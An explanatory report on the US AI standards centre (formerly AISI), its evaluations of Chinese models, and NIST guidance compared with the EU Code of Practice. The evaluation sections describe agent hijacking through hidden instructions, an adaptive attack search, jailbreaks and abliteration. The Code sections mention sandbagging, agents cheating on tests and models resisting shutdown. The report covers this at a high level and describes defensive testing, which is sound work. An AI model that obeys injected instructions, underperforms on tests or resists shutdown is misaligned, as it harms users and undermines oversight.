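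- evaluate frontier models for national security risks, including chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons
- study Chinese models for censorship and agreement with Communist Party "talking points"
- help to gather intelligence on foreign frontier AI projects
- help to write security standards for data centres that handle sensitive government work
- strengthen the government's ability to respond to AI incidents
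- support research on interpretability, control and robustness

Interpretability means understanding how a model reaches its answers, control means keeping AI systems under human direction, and robustness means withstanding attacks. All three are established subjects in AI safety research, so the White House restored part of what Lutnick had left out of his list, although it rarely called such work "safety".

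The plan also directed NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the AI RMF. A bank could still check whether its lending model treats women worse than men, and would still be subject to American discrimination law. But the change would move NIST's advice further from the AI Act, whose rules on systemic risk also cover large-scale manipulation and harm to fundamental rights. A company using the revised framework to prepare for European rules would have more gaps to fill.

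*National Security and the AI Action Plan*, by the law firm Steptoe, suggested that the centre's evaluations could prompt other agencies to make rules, though the centre cannot make rules itself. If the centre found that a foreign model leaked its users' data, for example, an agency with authority over government purchases could ban the model from federal computers.

### The priorities of March 2026

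In March 2026, the centre's chief of staff, Andrew Kane, presented five focus areas to NIST's advisory committee:

- support the adoption of AI throughout the American economy
- shape international conditions in favour of American AI
- track competition between the US and China
- support the secure deployment of American AI
- protect American AI from adversaries

All five items on the list are about the US, its economy or its AI, and none contains the word "safety". Someone who read only this list might think that the centre now mainly promotes trade and also does some security work.

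The rest of the presentation gives a different impression. Staff were testing models for dangerous abilities in hacking, chemistry and biology. They had studied how AI agents cheat on tests to get higher scores and were preparing guidelines on agent security. They had asked the public for advice on this and received about 400 submissions.

One large project was about agent hijacking, an attack using hidden instructions that the International Network had also tested. The centre's staff built an imitation of Google's office software and used language models to fill it with thousands of realistic files. They could then plant hidden instructions there and see which ones agents obeyed.

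Fixed lists of attacks tend to make agents look safer than they are, because a real attacker can adapt. The staff therefore wrote a program that tries many attacks, keeps the most successful, alters them and tries again. The time this search takes to succeed is a rough measure of how hard an agent is to hijack. NIST published the first results of the hijacking project in January 2025, when the centre was still called the AI Safety Institute. The project is good evidence that at least some safety research continued after the renaming.

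The consortium of outside organisations that supports NIST's AI work changed in a similar way. In late 2024, it had about 280 members, and the Department of Commerce described it as "dedicated to AI safety". By March 2026, it had more than 290 members, and NIST was calling it the "NIST AI Consortium", without the word "safety", and planning a "re-envisioned" version. On its news page, NIST describes the consortium's new focus as "AI innovation and adoption", but the six task groups work on measurement and evaluation.

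### The order on "Super Intelligence"

Trump signed Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), on 29 September 2026. The signing followed a White House summit with technology executives, some of whom signed a separate accord (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). At the event, Vance praised the administration for preferring to work with AI companies rather than regulate them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

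The order directs agencies to use "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in new letters, websites, reports and policy documents, as far as the law permits. *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026), an analysis by the American law firm Wiley, explains that the order does not change existing laws, regulations, contracts or grants. A company with a federal contract to supply an "AI system" still has the same obligations.

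Researchers usually use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system that far surpasses people at almost every mental task. The order uses "Super Intelligence" much more broadly, for now including everything that meets an existing legal definition of AI, which covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that people have set. An email filter that predicts which messages are spam could therefore count as Super Intelligence. Terrill (2026) reports in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon* that some experts consider the term more aspirational than accurate.

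The legal definition of SI could still change, though only Congress can change it. Trump gave his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to propose a definition for Congress to enact, according to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026). That put the deadline in late November. A narrower definition might limit some federal programmes to the most capable systems, while a broader one might bring in more software.

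Agencies changed their websites first. By the day after the order, NIST had retitled its main AI page *Super intelligence* (2017), but the page kept the AI RMF's old name. NASA changed the title of a 2024 explanatory page to *What is Super Intelligence?*. The White House's *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives* describes even orders from 2025 as being about SI. The site also adapts the Action Plan's argument about standards: "Whoever builds the largest SI ecosystem will set the global standards".

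The centre adopted the same change of vocabulary with its new name, and its page on the NIST website lists the six duties from June 2025 with "SI" in place of "AI". The only other notable difference is that the centre now works on standards with "NIST staff", whereas Lutnick had named NIST's Information Technology Laboratory. The centre's remit is as broad as before, since SI still covers everything that the law calls AI.

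The new terms can still cause practical problems. Wiley warns that federal terms may diverge from those in international standards, state laws and companies' own compliance programmes. A developer might have to call the same model an "SI system" in an American bid and an "AI system" in its European documentation. This is a minor inconvenience while the two terms mean the same thing, but the problem would grow if Congress defined SI differently. The order also conflicts with the first aim of the 2022 Roadmap, that officials on both sides use compatible terms. The joint glossary contains an agreed definition of "AI system" but does not mention "Super Intelligence".

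### Money and a basis in law

The centre's duties have grown faster than its budget. Congress provided up to $10 million for US AISI in 2024, and the centre's annual budget was still about $10 million in 2026. The administration has requested $27 million for 2027, along with 34 more AI posts across NIST, some of which may be outside the centre.

Jay Obernolte, a Republican member of the House who sponsors a bill to put the centre into law, said it probably needs close to $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. That is ten times its recent budget and nearly four times the request for 2027. It would probably give the centre slightly more money than UK AISI, whose budget is about six to eight times the centre's. Kratsios told lawmakers that the centre would benefit from more resources, so the disagreement seems to be mainly about the amount.

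A larger budget would not make the centre permanent. Congress usually sets an agency's purpose in one law and its funding in another, so it can fund a body for years without defining its tasks. In 2024, the House Science Committee approved the AI Advancement and Reliability Act, which would have authorised a similar centre, but Congress did not pass it before the term ended. A bipartisan group of senators reintroduced a bill on AI standards and testing facilities, and the House committee unanimously approved Obernolte's approach in June 2026.

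A statute could set duties that a commerce secretary cannot remove with a press release. It would also give foreign partners more confidence that the centre they work with will exist after the next election. But it could have drawbacks for Europe if Congress included the duty to resist foreign regulation.

Some outside experts want a much bigger organisation. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes a "CAISI+" with separate divisions for evaluations, emergency response and research. It argues that trusted safety tests would help American companies as well as the public, much as NIST's encryption standards did. It also argues that a catastrophic accident could damage the AI industry as Three Mile Island damaged nuclear power.

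### Continuity or a move away from safety

Several observers saw the June 2025 change as mostly a change of name. FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* noted a shift away from the term "safety" but described the centre's main role as "more or less the same". Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, welcomed "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". He also called on lawmakers to give the centre enough resources and authority, according to MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*.

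Later events support much of this view. The centre renewed its partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic, signed agreements with other developers and kept testing models for dangerous abilities. In late 2026, it sought comments on draft guidance about measuring uplift, a subject that would have fitted easily into the old institute's work. Uplift is how much better a person performs a task, often a dangerous one, with an AI model than without it.

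The argument that American policy really moved away from safety rests on how the government chooses between aims. US AISI's founders saw safety as the institute's purpose and expected it to benefit innovation. Lutnick put innovation first and asked the centre to keep it secure. An official who could not fund everything might set different priorities under his instructions, for example by studying how quickly American businesses adopt AI before studying whether models deceive their users. Lutnick also left out tasks that mattered to people worried about fake images, unfair treatment or other harms outside national security.

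The dispute is partly about what "safety" means. If it mainly means protection against hacking and weapons, the centre has continued the most important work and in some ways expanded it. But the centre has retreated from work on discrimination, manipulation and the wider effects of AI on society, which others also count as safety. The EU takes this broader view in the AI Act, so European officials have lost more common ground with the centre than its testing record suggests.

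## The US evaluations of Chinese models

The NIST centre has published evaluations of models from three Chinese developers since September 2025, all under the name CAISI, which it used until autumn 2026. These reports are the fullest recent public account of how it tests models. In May 2026, CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro, then the most capable Chinese model it had tested, was about eight months behind the best American models. A July report suggested a smaller gap for another Chinese model, but CAISI had changed some of the tests. There appears to be no public record of the AI Office using or repeating any of these results.

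### The tests of DeepSeek V4 Pro

DeepSeek is a Chinese company that publishes the weights of its models. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro in April 2026 on nine benchmarks in five areas: hacking, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics.

The hacking benchmark, CTF-Archive-Diamond, has 285 difficult challenges from a training platform at Arizona State University. The software engineering tasks were to fix reported bugs in real programs (SWE-Bench Verified) and to rewrite command-line tools in a different programming language (PortBench). The science questions were at the level of international olympiads and doctoral research, and the mathematics problems came from three competitions for school students.

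Two of the nine benchmarks were not public. CAISI built PortBench and keeps the tasks secret. The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit, owns the version of ARC-AGI-2 that CAISI used to test abstract reasoning, and only a few outsiders may have seen its tasks. Secrecy matters because developers train models on huge amounts of internet text. If that text includes a benchmark's answers, a high score may only show that the model has memorised them.

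CAISI compared V4 Pro with three American models. GPT-5.5 was the strongest of them, Opus 4.6 was about two months old, and GPT-5.4 mini was a cheaper model. All the scores are percentages except the last row:

| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | 71 | 46 | 32 | 32 |
| PortBench (software, private) | 78 | 60 | 41 | 44 |
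| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | 81 | 79 | 73 | 74 |
| FrontierScience | 79 | 72 | 74 | 74 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 96 | 91 | 87 | 90 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (reasoning, semi-private) | 79 | 63 | Not given | 46 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 100 | 92 | 90 | 97 |
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | 96 | 95 | 93 | 96 |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 99 | 94 | 92 | 96 |
| Combined score, in points | 1260 | 999 | 749 | 800 |

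The gap varied widely between tests. V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics tests, but these are now too easy for leading models to be very informative. It was far behind GPT-5.5 on hacking, PortBench and abstract reasoning. Its hacking score is partly an estimate, because CAISI ran only some of the challenges and calculated the rest from those results.

### The computing budget

An agent that can keep trying will solve more tasks, so CAISI gave every model the same budget. It allowed 1 million "weighted tokens" per task for hacking and PortBench, and 500,000 for SWE-Bench Verified. The formula appears in CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026):

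weighted tokens = output + 0.23 × unique input + 0.02 × total input

An agent rereads much of its earlier work at every step, so its total input can be very large. Suppose it writes 300,000 tokens and reads 400,000 different ones, and rereading brings its total input to 20 million. It has used 300,000 + 92,000 + 400,000 = 792,000 weighted tokens and can continue. The weights roughly follow what developers charge, since rereading stored text is much cheaper than writing new text.

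CAISI ran V4 Pro on rented cloud computers with the settings DeepSeek recommends. A badly configured model can look weaker than it is, so the staff first checked that they could reproduce DeepSeek's published score on GPQA-Diamond.

### From test scores to a gap in months

CAISI combined the results with a method from educational testing called item response theory. Examiners use it to estimate how able each student is and how hard each question is from a table of right and wrong answers. CAISI treated the models as students and the tasks as questions. In its version, the probability *p* that a model with ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ is:

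*p* = 1 ÷ (1 + e<sup>−(θ − δ)</sup>)

If the ability equals the difficulty, the exponent is zero and the model has a 50% chance of solving the task. CAISI finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results. It gives the five areas equal weight, so the three mathematics tests together count as much as abstract reasoning. It then converts the abilities to points on the scale that the British and American institutes later used for Kimi K3, where 400 more points mean ten times the odds of solving a task.

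GPT-5.5 scored 1260 points and V4 Pro scored 800. To see what this difference means, take a task that V4 Pro has a 50% chance of solving:

1. The difference is 1260 − 800 = 460 points.
2. The odds are 10<sup>460/400</sup>, or about 14 times as high for GPT-5.5.
3. V4 Pro's odds on this task are 1 to 1, so GPT-5.5's are 14 to 1.
4. GPT-5.5's chance is 14 ÷ 15, or about 93%.

On a harder task that V4 Pro solves 20% of the time, the same difference would give GPT-5.5 a chance of about 78%.

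To convert the gap from points to months, CAISI looked for the American model that had reached a similar level earlier and found GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months before. CAISI also fitted trend lines to the leading models of both countries, using 16 benchmarks and 35 models, and found a typical American lead of about the same length.

The random error in this estimate is small. CAISI gives V4 Pro's score a margin of 28 points either way, which is about two weeks of progress if American models gained about 460 points in eight months. The choice of tests matters much more. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose for its own technical report, V4 Pro was about level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were only two months old. CAISI committed to its benchmarks before it saw the results, so it could not drop tests on which V4 Pro did well. This makes its estimate more credible than DeepSeek's,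 but a different set of benchmarks chosen in advance might still have given six months or ten.

### The cost comparison

A model that is eight months behind may still be the better purchase if it is cheap. To compare costs, CAISI excluded American models that performed significantly worse than V4 Pro on public benchmarks or cost significantly more per token, which left only GPT-5.4 mini.

The staff then calculated what each model spent on the tasks that both had solved. Developers charge different prices for new input, stored input and output:

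| Price per million tokens | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| New input | $1.74 | $0.75 |
| Stored input | $0.0145 | $0.075 |
| Output | $3.48 | $4.50 |

Neither model is cheaper for every type of token, so the total cost depends on how many input, cached input and output tokens a model uses to find the answer. V4 Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, with results ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. CAISI left out PortBench because the comparison method could not handle partial scores, and ARC-AGI-2 because of technical problems with GPT-5.4 mini.

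### How the gap and the methods changed

CAISI's first evaluation of Chinese models, in September 2025, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the best American model solved over 20% more hacking and software tasks than the best DeepSeek model. An American model also cost 35% less on average for similar performance, though seven months later the cost comparison favoured DeepSeek.

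| Report | Chinese models | Capability tests | Level compared with American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | 13 benchmarks | Behind on almost every benchmark; no estimate in months |
| December 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | 8 benchmarks | Below GPT-5 and Opus 4 on hacking and software agents; no estimate in months |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 9 benchmarks | Similar to GPT-5, about 8 months older |
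| July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | 9 benchmarks | Similar to GPT-5.2, about 6 months older; on hacking, similar to Opus 4.6, about 4 months older |
| July 2026, with UK AISI | Kimi K3 | 2 hacking tests | Well below the best; no overall estimate |

The gap in the table falls from eight months in May to six in July. The gap may have shrunk, but CAISI also changed the tests. It dropped ARC-AGI-2, an abstract reasoning test on which V4 Pro had done badly, and added a new hacking test. If GLM-5.2 was also weak at abstract reasoning, the old tests would have shown a larger gap. On PortBench, which CAISI used both times, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and V4 Pro 44%, too close to tell apart.

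Before CAISI published its results, Silicon Valley figures had praised GLM-5.2 for matching the agentic abilities of Anthropic's Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). Z.ai itself placed the model between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on coding. CAISI judged it probably the best open-weight model for coding but measured it well below even the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

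Z.ai released a successor, GLM-5.3, on 14 August 2026. CAISI assessed its hacking abilities on 17 September and found them the strongest of any open-weight model. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written for the research group Epoch AI, put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the best closed models, compared with CAISI's estimate of four months for the older GLM-5.2. The difference probably comes from the tests, since a new model is unlikely to lag further than its predecessor so soon.

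### Hijacking and misuse

CAISI reports security separately from ability because a capable model can still be easy to turn against its user. In the September 2025 evaluation, agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as American frontier models to follow malicious instructions hidden in the material they processed. In the simulation, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details.

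GLM-5.2 did much better. CAISI tried 31 publicly known attacks, hidden in emails, calendar entries and documents, with four malicious goals. It ran a separate trial to find the most effective attack for each combination, then used that attack in the real test. None of these attacks hijacked the model. CAISI also used its program that keeps altering attacks until one works. GLM-5.2 resisted this program for longer than other open-weight models but not as long as the American closed ones. This second result is less certain because it covers only one goal and one way of delivering the attack.

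The 2025 DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 malicious hacking requests, even when testers used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. But when CAISI gave it ten tasks that involved building a working exploit, without saying the purpose was criminal, it never refused. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models, though less often than other Chinese ones.

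These tests cover only what a user can achieve by typing prompts. Someone who has downloaded an open-weight model can also alter its weights to remove its refusals, a technique called abliteration, so even good refusals protect against casual misuse but not against a skilled attacker. Because the tests don't cover such changes, CAISI calls its findings a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model.

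GLM-5.3 seems to have weak defences even against prompts. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get past the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. They report that the same attacks failed against models from Anthropic, which employs them and competes with Z.ai.

### Political censorship

In September 2025, CAISI also found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models.

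The language of the question can affect the result as much as the choice of model. In its December 2025 evaluation of Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking, CAISI found that the model agreed with about 26% of party talking points in Chinese and 7% in English, and with very few in Spanish and Arabic. Someone testing only in English could therefore have concluded that the model was hardly censored.

CAISI had added questions since September and warned that the two sets of censorship scores were not comparable, so they cannot show whether Chinese models are becoming more or less censored. The later reports on V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 contain no censorship results, although the AI Action Plan had asked for censorship testing.

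### Objections to the reports

The choice of American models can make a Chinese model look better or worse. The 2025 cost claim rested on a single American model. CAISI again used only one in 2026, but it published its selection rule, which put DeepSeek at a disadvantage by excluding more expensive American models. A bigger weakness is that the 2026 tables include no American open-weight model, although the 2025 tables did. This matters to companies that want to run a model on their own computers, because they cannot do that with GPT-5.4 mini, despite its low price.

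In the GLM-5.2 report, as in the Kimi K3 test, CAISI compared the Chinese model's abilities with those of American models that had some safeguards switched off. It also included Anthropic's restricted Mythos Preview. The comparison shows what American developers can build but overstates the lead an ordinary customer would notice.

Outsiders cannot check results from secret tests. One of the largest gaps was on PortBench, and in May CAISI had only promised to publish a detailed description of the test later. Secrecy does prevent models from memorising the answers, and V4 Pro was also far behind on CTF-Archive-Diamond, which CAISI describes as public, and on ARC-AGI-2, which an outside organisation wrote. The tests of hijacking and misuse are harder to defend against this criticism, because CAISI built them privately and other testers have no equivalent set to compare them with.

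The centre belongs to the Commerce Department, whose job is to promote American business. When the centre published its 2025 evaluation, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that "American AI dominates" and called relying on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". The centre has still published at least two results that contradict him, reporting that V4 Pro was usually cheaper than its American rival and that GLM-5.2 resisted every public hijacking attack. It also used Z.ai's own recommended prompt for the mathematics tests, which raised GLM-5.2's scores by 5 to 10%. These choices suggest that the staff tried to measure fairly, but what the centre publishes is still biased because it reports security findings about Chinese models without equally detailed reports on American ones.

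Politicians have also drawn opposite conclusions from the centre's work. Lutnick used it to argue that China was far behind. In a joint report with the House's select committee on China, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) cited the finding on GLM-5.3 as evidence that China was catching up. It argued that Americans could no longer assume a safe six-month lead in hacking. The committees recommended keeping better track of where companies use Chinese open-weight models and building an American alternative to them.

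"GLM-5.2" can mean either a service on Z.ai's computers, which may filter requests and store users' data, or a file that a company downloads and runs itself, without sending anything to China. CAISI tested the downloaded file and warned that the online service might give different results, especially on security. CAISI ran a compressed version, which stores each number in 8 bits instead of 16, because Z.ai appears to use that version for its own customers.

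In the misuse tests, the American models had the filters that their developers add to the public service, while the Chinese models had only their built-in refusals. CAISI's reason is that someone who hosts a Chinese model would use it without such filters, while a user of the American service would have them. That makes the comparison fair for a company choosing between the two, but the results cannot show whether Chinese developers are worse at training models to refuse.

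### Repetition by other governments

Britain has done the most to check the American results. Its AI Security Institute took part in the joint test of Kimi K3 and ran its own tests of GLM-5.2. On narrow hacking tasks, it also found GLM-5.2 similar to Opus 4.6, which supports CAISI's estimate of a lag of about four months. On other tests, the model was closer to Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, which would make the lag about seven months.

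CAISI's scores changed slightly between reports. GLM-5.2 scored 21% on the exploit-building benchmark in the assessment dated 8 July and 24% in the joint test published two weeks later. The difference is larger than the stated error of about one percentage point, so the testers may have changed their set-up.

Japan's AI Safety Institute also evaluated GLM-5.3 and reported on 30 October 2026 that the model was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

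The AI Office could do the same without US help or Chinese permission, because it can download the weights. It would also have reasons to run its own tests instead of relying on CAISI's. CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking for censorship in English, Chinese, Spanish and Arabic, so its results don't show how the model answers in German or Polish. The AI Office would also need evidence on the AI Act's systemic risks, several of which CAISI did not test for.

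## American guidelines and the European Code of Practice compared

NIST's guidelines and the EU's Code of Practice cover much of the same work for developers of advanced models. Under both, a developer should work out how someone could misuse a model, test whether the model would help with that misuse, add safeguards and monitor what happens after release. The main difference is enforcement. NIST can only advise, whereas a developer that signs the Code must report its results to the AI Office, which can enforce the underlying law. A developer can use one well-designed test for both, but the EU asks for more documentation and usually for outside evaluators. The US and EU differ more on technical standards, and the EU has postponed the duties that depend most on those standards.

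### The draft on misuse risk

US AISI published the first draft of its guidelines on misuse, NIST AI 800-1, in July 2024. More than 70 experts commented on it, according to NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*. The institute released a second draft on 15 January 2025, five days before Donald Trump returned to office. NIST's list of the centre's publications, which runs to late November 2026, includes no final version. The draft relies partly on President Biden's executive order on AI. Trump revoked that order, which may be one reason the centre has not finished the guidelines.

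NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) covers models with at least tens of billions of parameters that perform well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that seriously threaten security or public health. There is no computing threshold. The guidelines deal only with deliberate misuse, such as hacking, weapons development and the creation of sexual images of children, and leave out accidents. They set seven objectives:

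1. Identify how people might misuse the model, before training it.
2. Plan which safeguards each expected ability would require.
3. Protect the model from theft, if theft would add to the danger.
4. Measure dangerous abilities and try to defeat the safeguards.
5. Add safeguards, and limit or delay the release if they are not good enough.
6. Monitor the model for misuse and respond to it.
7. Tell the public and other companies how the organisation manages the risk.

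For the first objective, NIST advises developers to study "proxy models" (similar models already in use) and to write "threat profiles". A threat profile describes who might misuse the model, the chain of tasks they would have to complete, where the model could help, and the possible harm. The draft's appendix on chemical and biological risks suggests three kinds of non-state attacker: an organised violent group, an individual with advanced scientific training, and a lone actor or small group with little expertise. The distinction matters because a model that saves an expert a week of reading may be no use to a beginner who cannot run a laboratory.

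NIST wants developers to assess marginal risk, meaning the danger a model adds to what people can already do with search engines, textbooks and existing models. This prevents developers from treating ordinary knowledge as a new threat, but including existing models in the comparison can hide cumulative risk. If each of five successive models raises a beginner's chance of completing a dangerous task by four percentage points, every developer can truthfully report a small marginal risk, although the chance has risen by 20 points in total.

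To save effort, NIST says, developers can first test a model on a task much easier than the dangerous one. If the model fails, it probably can't do the dangerous task either, and the developer can avoid an expensive experiment. Passing shows little about whether it can do the dangerous task, so the developer should then move on to more realistic tests. NIST also admits that safeguards are often brittle and that testers may lack the time and resources of a real attacker. It therefore suggests that developers leave a margin of safety, in case the risk after release is higher than they estimated.

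### Guidance on benchmarks, statistics, monitoring and uplift

The centre's later documents are mostly about measurement. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduces AI 800-2, a draft for technical staff at organisations that test AI. The draft groups its advice into three stages: choosing the aim and the benchmark, running the test, and analysing and reporting the results. The centre notes that organisations cannot answer every question with automated benchmarks, but that the benchmarks are useful to those short of time, money or expertise.

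Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) drew the centre's attention to its researchers' work on the reliability of AI agents. Average scores can hide differences in reliability. One agent might always succeed at the same eight tasks out of ten, while another has an 80% chance of success at each task on each attempt. Both average 80%, but the second has only a 33% chance of completing a given task five times in a row (0.8<sup>5</sup>). A company that wants to automate a daily task would need to know which kind of agent it is buying.

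AI 800-3 is about statistics. In it, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, recommend that testers state explicitly which statistical model they are using. One issue is the difference between a model's accuracy on a particular benchmark and its accuracy on all questions of that kind. Take a benchmark with 100 questions, of which a model always answers the same 70 correctly. Its accuracy on that benchmark is exactly 70%, however often the testers repeat the test. But the 100 questions are only a sample of those the testers could have asked. As an estimate of accuracy on the wider set, 70% has a standard error of:

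√(0.7 × 0.3 ÷ 100) ≈ 4.6 percentage points

A tester who reports only the first kind of accuracy can therefore seem much more certain than the evidence allows. Keller and colleagues use generalised linear mixed models, which estimate an AI model's ability and the difficulty of each question together. These are closely related to the item response theory that CAISI used to compare DeepSeek V4 Pro with American models. Such methods can measure uncertainty more precisely than simple averages, but only if the tester specifies them correctly, as the trade publication ExecutiveGov notes.

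The centre held workshops with practitioners and reviewed published research for AI 800-4, which covers monitoring AI after release. The document surveys current practices and unsolved problems, so it gives developers less direct instruction than AI 800-1 does. The newest document, SP 2400-801, concerns uplift, the difference an AI model makes to a person's performance. The centre asked for comments on it in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026).

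| Document | Subject | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI 800-1 | Managing misuse risk | Second draft, January 2025 |
| AI 800-2 | Automated benchmarks | Draft, January 2026; comments closed on 31 March |
| AI 800-3 | Statistics for evaluations | Published February 2026 |
| AI 800-4 | Monitoring after release | Published March 2026 |
| SP 2400-801 | Measuring uplift | Draft, November 2026; comments open until 22 February 2027 |

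The advice on what to do about test results is still the January 2025 draft, while most of the advice on how to test a model is newer. That fits the centre's move towards measurement under the Trump administration.

### The Code's rules on risk

The Code of Practice has three chapters. The transparency and copyright chapters are for all providers of general-purpose models, while the Safety and Security chapter is only for providers of models with systemic risk. Independent experts appointed by the Commission led the drafting over nine months, with comments from companies, researchers and campaigners. The chairs expected about 5 to 15 companies to be subject to the safety chapter, according to their statement in the Future of Life Institute's copy of the *Safety & Security Chapter*.

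Signatories must always consider chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, loss of human control over a model, large-scale cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other systemic risks to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights and society. For each risk they find, they write scenarios of how it could lead to harm. These scenarios serve much the same purpose as NIST's threat profiles but cover more types of risk. A developer that followed only AI 800-1 would have no reason to examine whether its model might resist being shut down, because that can happen without misuse.

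The developer then divides each risk into tiers. Tiers must be measurable and based on the model's capabilities, and at least one must lie above the level the model has reached. For biological weapons, a model might reach a low tier if it helps trained scientists work faster, and a high tier if it enables beginners to complete steps they would otherwise fail. The developer must explain which safeguards each tier would require, leave a safety margin, and estimate when its models will reach the next tier. It may release the model only if it judges the risks acceptable.

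The EU and NIST both let developers set their own acceptable level of risk, but the Code makes that level harder to change later. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* argues that companies must now decide in advance which capabilities would be unacceptable, whereas previously they could use their discretion around the time of release. The AI Office also receives the developer's reasons, so it can object to a risk tier that seems too lenient.

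### Evaluations and outside evaluators

The Code's rules on evaluations are stricter than NIST's advice, though they rest on similar ideas. An evaluation must give accurate results in the test setting, provide evidence of the model's behaviour outside it, and be reproducible. Testers must draw out at least as much of the model's capability as a likely attacker could, for example by giving it tools or training it further. They must also guard against "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately does worse because it detects a test. Testers should have access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. The drafters considered 20 business days long enough for most evaluations.

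A signatory must normally also have outside evaluators test the model before release. These evaluators may not depend on the developer financially, operationally or through its management. One of the two exceptions is for a developer that looks early for qualified evaluators and finds none. It must take the added uncertainty into account when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

The second exception is for models that are "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, which means, among other things, that they score no higher on relevant benchmarks. This spares developers from repeating a full assessment for every minor variant. However, a model can qualify as the reference if it was on the market before the Code came out, provided the developer knows enough about it and has no other reason to think its risks unacceptable. Some reference models may therefore never have gone through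 the full assessment. This matters less as time passes, because new models tend to be more capable than any on the market before July 2025.

Under the European Code, a developer that has released a model must give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to it. The developer may not punish evaluators for publishing their findings if they follow certain rules, and it can usually delay publication by no more than 30 business days. NIST also recommends protecting researchers who act in good faith and suggests paying people who find flaws, but a developer can decline to do either.

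The AI Office is still working out who counts as a qualified evaluator. In July 2026, it presented a proposed system for scoring evaluators' expertise and independence to experts from 19 organisations. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* reports that the experts suggested clarifications, including on how to score financial independence. Financial independence is a difficulty in a small field because an evaluator that earns most of its income from one developer has a reason not to upset it.

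The AI Office is also exploring "embedded evaluations", in which outsiders get access similar to an employee's to a company's internal models, staff and documents for an extended period. They might see how the company uses an unreleased model. According to the European Commission's *Call for participants*, a workshop in January 2027 will discuss what evaluators should be able to see, what they may publish and who should grade them. The AI Office has not made these evaluations compulsory.

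### Reports and security

Signatories give the AI Office two main documents. The first is a Framework, which describes how the company manages systemic risks across its models. The company sends an unredacted copy within five business days of giving it final approval. The second is a Model Report on each model or group of related models. In it, the company justifies its decision to release the model, describes its tests and safeguards, and includes at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Officials can use these samples to check whether a grader marked the answers sensibly.

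The Model Report is due by the time the model goes on sale. If the AI Office believes a developer is acting in good faith, the developer can send a shorter interim report first and the full one up to 15 business days later. A model could therefore be in public use for three weeks before European officials see the complete test results. Developers must update the reports for their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions. They must also report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm.

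The public gets much less information, because signatories publish summaries of their Frameworks and Model Reports only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they can remove commercially sensitive details. NIST's draft goes further on paper by recommending regular public reports on methods and results. An American developer that followed this advice closely might publish more than a European signatory, but a cautious one that ignored it would publish less.

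On security, the Code sets a minimum list of attackers to defend against, including insiders, and outside groups roughly as strong as ten experienced professionals with several months, a budget of up to €1 million and their own attack infrastructure. NIST lets developers decide which attackers to defend against. The Code exempts a model from its security rules if an open-weight model, which anyone can download, is more capable, because stealing the weaker model would add little danger. As open-weight models improve, more companies will qualify for this exemption.

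### Who signed the Code and what signing changes

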